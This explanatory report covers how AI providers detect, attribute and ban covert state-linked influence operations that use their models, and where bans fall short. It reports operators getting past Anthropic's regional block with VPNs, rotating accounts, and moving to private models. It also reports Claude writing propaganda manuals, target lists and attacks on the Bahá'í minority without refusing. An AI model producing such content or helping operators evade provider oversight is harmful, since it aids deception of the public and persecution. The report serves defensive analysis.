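Staff in many operations have to account for their work. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), Chinese propagandists had ChatGPT write performance reviews that described their posts for their bosses. The operators of Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America, mainly used ChatGPT for reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, according to *Bot Mutiny*, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Software that looked only for propaganda would therefore have missed most of this activity. The reports also exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to NPR.

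Such documents show what people planned or claimed, which may differ from what they did. The main user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT translate a list of services for clients and edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground that matched these proposals. Perhaps no client accepted them, or the work left no public trace.

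A provider also can't see what operators do with other companies' models. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and had ChatGPT alter an image that seemed to come from Gemini. The posts and memes attacking Takaichi that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models.

### Three Iranian institutions

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. Three users got around this with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, which hid their location but not what they typed. They repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs, and the documents they worked on had institutional branding in the footers. They had a practical reason to share these details, since a model can write a better plan for a ministry if the user says which ministry will read it.

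One user worked for or within the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to Iran's culture ministry and has a network of cultural attachés abroad. The user had Claude help prepare a nine-part programme for influencing foreign audiences and complete plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. The user wrote that the attachés' job was "not to be the narrator, but the director".

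The second account belonged to an operation at the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in north-eastern Iran. The office ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Its leaders also ran a content factory called Manjanegh ("catapult"), where dozens of activists repackaged the Iranian security services' public reports under personas that appeared unconnected to those services. Paid campaigns then spread this material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

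Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. This user had Claude write messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson. The operation attributed false claims to American research institutions, including Brookings and RAND, in a campaign about the 2026 war with the United States and Israel.

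Across the three operations, Claude produced operating manuals, sets of personas, and lists of foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures to target. It worked in six languages, and the operators planned to reach 20. Some of the content attacked the Bahá'í, a religious minority that Iran persecutes. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. Much of the work was administrative and might have looked like ordinary government planning, but that doesn't explain why Claude produced the attacks on the Bahá'í.

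The users' own statements would be weak evidence alone, since someone could falsely claim to work for an Iranian ministry. Anthropic also had the branded documents, checked public information about the people involved and, for the Bina official, used technical data from the account. An impostor would have had little to gain from keeping up the pretence through long private conversations with an AI. Anthropic is more cautious about who gave the orders, concluding only that each user worked "within or on behalf of" the institution, which could include a contractor.

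### Matching private text to public posts

A provider's investigators search public sites for text that its model wrote, to find out whether anyone published it. Because they know their model wrote the text, they have a large advantage over outsiders, who have to guess from the style whether AI wrote something. Naushad UzZaman of the technology company Blackbird.AI said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that reliable detectors of AI-written text did not exist and probably never would.

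OpenAI found exact matches on X and Telegram for many of the comments that Rybar's user had generated. The accounts that posted them had no declared link to Rybar, and OpenAI could not tell how they had obtained the text. In the Trolling Stone operation, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October, and it appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Some operators removed the long dashes that readers associate with AI. Removing them left a garbled sentence in one No Bell article on a Ghanaian news site, but the rest of the text still matched.

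OpenAI had no text to match in the campaign against Takaichi, so it searched for a hashtag, translated as "right-wing symbiont", from the user's status report. It found small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, many from accounts created in late October 2025, when the campaign began. One of the X accounts had also written nine replies to a single post by Li Ying that January, some of them insulting. The same ChatGPT user had described harassing Li, so the X account connected the two campaigns.

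Other matches are weaker. The user claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI found an X account from that time called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", but did not attribute it to any specific operation. The hoax was real, but the user could have read about it and claimed it was the work of colleagues.

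### How certain the attributions are

Investigators may know where a user is but not who employs them, or know the employer but not the client. The companies therefore state some claims more confidently than others.

| Case | Conclusion | Degree of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-linked network | Links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | High confidence |
| International Burke Institute | The ChatGPT accounts originated in Russia | Very likely |
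| No Bell | The ChatGPT account originated in Russia | Likely |
| American data centres | The users worked for a private Chinese technology company | Likely |
| Kenyan tweets | The operation was aligned with the ruling coalition | Plausible |
| Recruitment in Syria | The user was a contractor for Chinese state security, not part of it | Low confidence |

The low rating in the last row applies only to the choice between a contractor and a state agency. Anthropic was more confident that the recruitment served the Chinese government's interests. Readers can't compare OpenAI's "very likely" exactly with Anthropic's "high confidence", because the two companies don't use a shared scale.

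The published evidence doesn't always show why a company chose a particular confidence rating. In the UAE case, the instruction file named senior officials, but a consultant hoping to win a contract might have named them too. The user's payments for fake influencer accounts suggest more than a sales pitch, but Anthropic doesn't say where the money came from. Its high confidence may rest partly on evidence it hasn't published.

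In its June 2026 report, OpenAI was less specific about who was behind a second Chinese group, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The users asked about protests, petitions and police incidents in China, and their questions resembled the work of public security staff. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI judged that the group probably served the Communist Party's interests but could not identify the institution behind it. Some of the group's images had also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to connect the two.

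### Tips and shared evidence

After banning an operation's accounts, a provider can give other companies indicators to search for, such as web domains, account names and internet addresses. For LKM's fake newsrooms, Anthropic published a sample of the sites, their matching X accounts, and an identifier that linked the network to a single hosting account. A platform can use such a list to find accounts that never used Claude. Anthropic also builds detectors based on an operation's habits. It did so for the Bangladesh operation because it expected the operator to return with new accounts.

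AI providers find some operations through tips from other organizations. OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets, All Eyes on Wagner led it to the Central African operation, and Meta led OpenAI to No Bell. In that case, Meta banned the Facebook pages, having seen them and some of their administrators' locations, while OpenAI could see the drafts and the manager's comments and banned the writer.

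A platform can also take steps that a provider can't. After OpenAI exposed the Israeli company STOIC in 2024, KQED reported that Meta had banned the company and sent it a letter demanding that it stop.

Public reports can also serve as tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) credits an Anthropic report with revealing that the actor behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had stopped in 2024, was also behind an operation on Claude. Both companies had part of the evidence, but OpenAI made the connection only after Anthropic published its part. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also gave the authorities information on its two October 2026 cases.

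Companies that share tips could spread one another's mistakes. Anthropic reduced this risk by doing its own investigation after OpenAI's tip about Kenya. In another case, X independently reached the same conclusion as OpenAI and suspended a set of accounts connected to the Chinese group that criticised tariffs.

### How many operations the companies have reported

OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026. Its first report on them, in May 2024, covered five. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) lists four more as covert influence operations. It also lists a returning operation and one that combined influence with social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). In 2026 the company reported nine operations: four in February, two in June, one in August and two in October.

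Anthropic also reported nine influence cases in 2026, after describing one commercial network in its first threat report. It counted the three Iranian operations as one case and four Russian state-media operations as another, so counting each operation separately would raise the 2026 total to 14. It classified the case of the user with more than 255 synthetic accounts, who generated posts for both sides of Iranian politics, as surveillance.

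Adding the two companies' totals would count some actors twice, including the one behind A2Z. The totals also don't show how common these operations are. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. If its count rises next year, the company may have caught more operations, hired more investigators or decided to publish more of what it finds.

Google and Meta provide AI models and run large platforms, and their regular reports mainly describe accounts removed from those platforms. Google's bulletins, for example, list YouTube channels but not what the same operators may have asked Gemini to do. Meta's statement that every covert network in its latest report had used generative AI shows how widespread the practice is, but not which company's models the networks used.

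### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the public evidence in a case. OpenAI searched Norway's national research database and the University of Bergen's library for Manuel Godsin, No Bell's invented scholar, and found no trace of him. It then found the photograph used for Godsin on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site. Outsiders can repeat these searches, but they can't read the prompts that showed who was writing the articles.

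Earlier reporting by others can partly make up for this. Anthropic linked the user with the synthetic accounts to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The product's features closely resembled what Anthropic saw the user build. The journalists had a different source from Anthropic's, so their report supports the attribution. It doesn't confirm that S2T used the product on anyone in this case, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had.

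Independent checks matter most when the company has a stake in the case. OpenAI concluded that a network of fake X accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. A company accused of losing data has an interest in blaming a foreign operation. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's security records, but they don't have to rely entirely on its word about the accounts. All the accounts OpenAI checked were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X, which had its own records, suspended them.

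## Where provider bans fall short

A ban removes an operator's access to one company's models. The operator still has its staff, websites, social media accounts and sponsor. It can open a new account with the same company, switch to another company or run a model privately. Many operations also use AI for only a small part of their work.

### The return of Stop News

OpenAI first exposed the Russian operation Stop News in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators returned within a year, writing for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets. They also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling. The advertisements are consistent with the operators being a marketing company that also sells covert influence.

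In 2024 the operators had generated an unusual number of images with OpenAI's tools, but now they rarely did so and had started making short videos. An operator would paste in a long Russian text, have ChatGPT turn it into a script, and then ask for a French translation. For the most elaborate videos, the operator split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a prompt for each one, apparently for another company's video model, which OpenAI could not identify. One caption confused the French words "ces" and "ses", a mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so probably nobody with good French checked the finished video.

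Stop News remained small. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. An AI-generated newsreader did better on TikTok, where one video had 63,300 views, although another had 87. OpenAI now places the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, one category lower than in 2024.

Exposure may still have hampered the operators. The French agency VIGINUM found that the operators' use of AI-generated images "has fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. VIGINUM studied the operation from outside, so the operators probably didn't just switch to another company's image software. They may have decided that such images were too easy to recognise.

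Other operators also return after a ban or prepare for one. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic (2026) about Kenya concerned repeat offenders on OpenAI's own service. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 Claude accounts had spare accounts before Anthropic banned any of them.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

A large organisation may not need to return at all. In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. According to OpenAI, the user's plan had six parts:

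- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi;
- criticising Takaichi's position on immigration, with complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents;
- using fake accounts and local internet users to stir up complaints about the cost of living;
- accusing Takaichi of far-right sympathies;
- provoking anger about American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China;
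- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help, but two weeks later the user returned with a status report that covered the first five parts. The report also claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

How much the refusal hurt the campaign is unclear. In November, accounts began using a second version of its hashtag, with the same meaning but in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel had posted the same video under both versions, so the same people were probably correcting their own wording. A better model might have given them natural Japanese at the start. The platforms did more visible damage by removing many of the campaign's accounts within days.

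The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" by 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The user claimed that these teams worked on more than 300 foreign platforms, had over 100 tactics, and used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork, mostly with models on their own computers. The user named DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this or most of the figures.

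Some of the tactics hardly depended on AI. The user claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal. Plain-clothes officers had also put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters as if other people had put them up.

Earlier exposure had not stopped this work. In August 2023, Meta attributed the Spamouflage network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In May 2024, OpenAI exposed one of the network's websites, whose logo read "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The user described a site of the same name that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents.

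OpenAI learned of this only because the user was careless. The operators already had local models that could edit a report, and OpenAI gave them a reason to use those models next time by publishing what it learned.

### Small models on private computers

Olejnik's 2025 experiment shows how well an operator could manage without a hosted model. Four small models wrote 11,520 forum replies as eight personas, and another model scored them. The four were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral's Small 3.2, as well as Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser. Olejnik tested each persona in two settings, using 180 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In one setting, the persona replied to the original post. In the other, it replied to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind, so it had to argue with a strong opponent.

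| Measure (range across the four models) | Reply to the original post | Reply to a counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the persona's style, tone and position (1–5) | 4.07–4.39 | 4.05–4.34 |
| Adherence to the persona's ideology (0.9–4.6) | 3.39–3.75 | 3.88–4.05 |
| Extreme replies from far-left and far-right personas | 42–64% | 69–85% |
| Replies within 20% of the requested length | 3–25% | 20–59% |
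| Refusals | 0 | 0 |

The personas became more ideological when they had someone to argue with. The first two measures depended heavily on the persona's design and little on the choice of model. An operator who loses access to one model can therefore switch to another and keep the same personas. The models often ignored the requested length, but this hardly matters on a forum.

None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, so Olejnik puts the true refusal rate below about 0.026 per cent (3 / 11,520) with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to the requests in the experiment. Each asked for one opinionated comment, which many hosted models would also write, so the result doesn't show whether the small models would help harass a dissident. Olejnik also did not measure persuasion, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small open-weight model could be as persuasive as GPT-4o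 after training.

Olejnik concludes that defenders should focus on detecting campaigns, since restricting access to particular models may no longer prevent them. Providers cannot stop someone from running a model on a private computer by closing an account, and some model licences do not forbid deceptive use.

Olejnik also argued that covert operators cannot rely on a company that might expose them, and wrote that no confirmed state actor had yet run a significant operation on a hosted model. Later cases weaken this argument. The UAE-linked operator, for example, used Claude across hundreds of sessions, so some state-linked operators evidently find hosted models worth the risk. Nobody knows how many others have chosen private models, because providers cannot see activity on those models.

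### Requests that look like office work

Operators can also keep the deceptive part of a campaign away from the model. The Kenyan user often gave Claude batches of 50 pre-drafted tweets, and the operators had already decided the political message. In the Central African operation, Anthropic concluded from reused templates that most of the planning had happened before the user typed anything.

The people behind the posts about American data centres used ChatGPT for some very routine tasks. OpenAI found that they had it extract usernames from text, remove links and arrange data for spreadsheets. They also asked for code to automate logging in to several social media platforms, which is more suspicious but also useful to an honest marketing department. A user also requested a comic strip about a capacity auction (where a power grid operator buys a promise of future electricity supply). The user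 based it on reporting from a genuine regional newspaper.

A provider can tell such a user from a real cartoonist only by looking at the whole account, which means examining some innocent users' private conversations too.

Even when a provider identifies the operators, AI may have contributed little to the operation. According to Antoniuk, much of what the Social Research Center published was research by its own unwitting employees. Banning the operators' ChatGPT accounts removed the help they had been getting with reports and forgeries, but did not in itself close the centre or stop it from paying salaries.

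A small use of AI can still lead investigators to the rest of an operation. OpenAI started investigating the International Burke Institute because of some AI-generated social media posts, then found the institute's copied scholarship and an index that favoured Russia. OpenAI's published findings exposed the whole institute, although the ban affected only the posts.

### OpenAI's report on the data-centre accounts

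Providers also decide which operations the public hears about. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two groups of ChatGPT users in China who had criticised American technology policy. It named the groups "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs".

The first group, which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, spread its comments and comic strips on X with hashtags such as #datacenters. The second group produced cartoons that attacked American tariffs and depicted President Trump, and it told ChatGPT to leave out Xi Jinping. It also generated antisemitic comments and content in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. OpenAI thought the X accounts spreading false claims about stolen ChatGPT data belonged to the same network, although it had not found any of their text in its records.

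OpenAI compared this with a 2022 campaign against companies that mine or process rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Spamouflage accounts had attacked the Australian company Lynas over its plan to build a plant in Texas. The comparison makes it more plausible that Chinese operators would target a private company, but it doesn't show that the same people were involved.

Most of the posts OpenAI found received little or no response. OpenAI placed the second group's activity in Category One. "The debate existed already," OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

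OpenAI has a financial interest in that debate. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation* points out that the company has sought large sums to build data centres in the United States and "is not a neutral party". TechSpot objected to OpenAI's statement that the accounts had "claimed" data centres were raising prices, because Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267 per cent near them. That figure doesn't show how much of the increase the data centres caused, but it does show that the accounts didn't invent the complaint.

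The timing added to the suspicion. Five days before OpenAI published its findings, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-industry groups wanted Congress to investigate foreign influence on opposition to data centres. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA replied that corporations blame "outside agitators" to avoid legitimate criticism.

Some of the accusations had very little evidence to support them. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) describes how Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah, accused a local non-profit of working for the Chinese government. An employee said O'Leary had alleged payments of millions of dollars. Tax records showed the group's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, similar to earlier years. Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University had looked for a coordinated Chinese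 campaign against data centres and said, "We haven't found much."

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also has a political interest in the subject. Fortune (2025) reported that he was backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political action committees that opposes policies it thinks would help China overtake the United States in AI. According to a WIRED article quoted in Obsolete, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread a message from the network's sister organisation, Build American AI, that China's technological rise was a threat. None of this shows that Brockman or the network influenced OpenAI's investigators.

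Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the findings a convenient narrative for companies facing local opposition. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* predicted that the findings would strengthen the narrative of foreign interference, whatever OpenAI had concluded. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Washington policy institute FDD, took the threat more seriously and presented the case as an example of nations using deception to stop their rivals from building AI.

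OpenAI's account of the posts is fairly credible. It repeatedly said that the campaign's reach was negligible, though a company that wanted to discredit its opponents would have had reason to exaggerate it. Linvill's independent search also turned up little. OpenAI reported on such a weak campaign because it revealed which messages Chinese operators were testing. That is reasonable, but the publicity probably brought the comics to far more people than the fake accounts had.

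The choice of cases is much harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has also found fake accounts that praise data centres, and there is no evidence that it has. At least eight of the nine operations it reported in 2026 came, or probably came, from Russia, China or Iran. Anthropic's nine cases came from a wider range of countries, including France and Kenya, but none came from the United States. American operators may be rarer or better hidden. Investigators may also look harder for foreign ones, which are easier to ban if the provider does not offer its models in the operator's country.

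### When a ban deters an operator

A ban keeps an operator away from a hosted model only if getting back in costs more than that model saves. The earlier formula for the cost of a usable post makes it possible to estimate the threshold. Let h be the cost per post with the hosted model, a the cost with the best alternative, and n the number of usable posts the operator can make before the next ban. If each ban costs the operator K in time, new accounts and phone numbers, returning is not worthwhile when

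K > n(a − h).

In the earlier example, a post written with a hosted model cost 23.3 cents, because a reviewer paid $10 an hour checked 50 drafts an hour and could use nine in ten. Suppose drafts from a private model cost nothing except the same reviewer's time.

| Alternative | Cost per post | Ban must cost more than this if it comes after 100 posts | Ban must cost more than this if it comes after 10,000 posts |
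|---|---|---|---|
| Private model, 90% of drafts usable | $0.22 | Nothing, as the private model is cheaper | Nothing |
| Private model, 80% usable | $0.25 | $1.67 | $167 |
| Private model, 50% usable | $0.40 | $16.67 | $1,667 |
| Writing by hand | $2.00 | $177 | $17,667 |

How well a ban deters an operator depends heavily on how quickly it comes. If eight in ten of the private model's drafts are usable, a ban after 100 posts deters an operator who would need more than ten minutes of work to get back in. For a ban after 10,000 posts, that threshold rises to almost 17 hours. The table leaves out the cost of setting up a private model, but the operator pays that only once, while every ban brings new costs.

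Keeping an operator off one service ends the campaign only if the cheapest remaining method costs more than the sponsor is willing to pay. If accounts and distribution cost $8 per post, as in the earlier example, moving to a private model that costs 25 cents per post raises the total from $8.23 to $8.25, and few sponsors would end a campaign over that increase.

Operators can also keep much of their preparation after a ban. The user in the UAE-linked case kept the "Deadshot" persona and its instructions on a private platform, so another model could probably use the same files. A ban disrupts operators more when they use the model to build software. The Turkish vendor of the Malaysian platform used Claude Code to build its dashboards, and a weaker model might have taken much longer. But such operators also have more reason to come back.

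The formula omits the cost of exposure, which may be the operator's largest. If a provider's evidence leads platforms to remove personas with months of history, the operator has to build new ones, whichever model writes their posts. A company that sells influence operations may also lose clients if a provider publicly names it.

Bans probably do the most harm to operators with few people or skills. The user who was trying to recruit informants in Syria depended on Claude to understand Arabic, so losing access mid-conversation could mean losing the contact. A Chinese police unit with hundreds of staff and its own models can continue its operations after a ban.

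Early bans can also delay an operation, as when Anthropic banned the user with the stock of synthetic accounts while that project was still a pilot. A delay of a few weeks matters most just before an election, because the operation may miss the vote.

### Proposed remedies

Four proposals would address different weaknesses of bans. Companies could share more indicators of an operation, and independent auditors could check what providers publish. Platforms could require proof of personhood, a credential showing that each account belongs to a different human. Lawmakers could strengthen platforms' duties to find and remove deceptive networks.

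| Proposal | Would it slow returning operators? | Would it affect operators with private models? | Would it reveal selective reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared indicators | Yes | Only if they leave traces elsewhere | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Proof of personhood | Yes, by limiting their accounts | Yes | No |
| Duties on platforms | Yes | Yes | Only about the platforms' own removals |

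Sharing indicators is the easiest measure to expand because companies already do it. Operators can replace a web domain or an account name within hours, but they don't always do so. Even after OpenAI had exposed the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" site, the site helped it connect a new user to Spamouflage. Shared descriptions of behaviour should stay useful longer, since a team's habits are harder to change than its accounts.

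An independent audit would show how far to trust the public record, though it would do little to stop the operators. Auditors could check the evidence for each attribution and examine a random sample of the operations that a provider had banned without announcing them. They could then publish how many unannounced operations there were, where they came from and whom they favoured. If OpenAI had banned accounts that praised data centres, this information would reveal it. The provider should not be able to choose the sample. The auditors would need to see private conversations, so they would have to keep them strictly confidential.

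Proof of personhood would affect a network like the Malaysian one most. Verifying a thousand X accounts by text message costs about $100, but under a working credential system the operator would have to find a thousand willing people. The system would not stop paid influencers, the unwitting researchers in Latin America or anyone who rents out a credential. It could also endanger people who need anonymity. The Chinese user described police arresting and interrogating a young woman on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. A credential that a government could trace would make such arrests easier, so the system would have to hide the holder's identity even from the issuer.

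Imposing duties on platforms would affect the most operations, because almost every operator needs platforms to reach an audience, whichever model writes the posts. Olejnik recommends looking for coordination across platforms and acting against the infrastructure that campaigns share, such as account farms, scheduling software and networks that disguise internet addresses. This work can find campaigns that no AI provider has seen.

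But pressure to remove accounts quickly can also help the operators. The Chinese user described filing false reports against dissidents, some with AI-generated screenshots. The user quoted a security official as saying that operators had also forged documents from an American county court and submitted them to a platform to get content removed. The attempt was unfinished, but the official thought the method had potential. If a law penalised platforms only for leaving fake accounts online, they would have little reason to question such a document. The law would also need to penalise wrongful removals and give the people affected a quick appeal.
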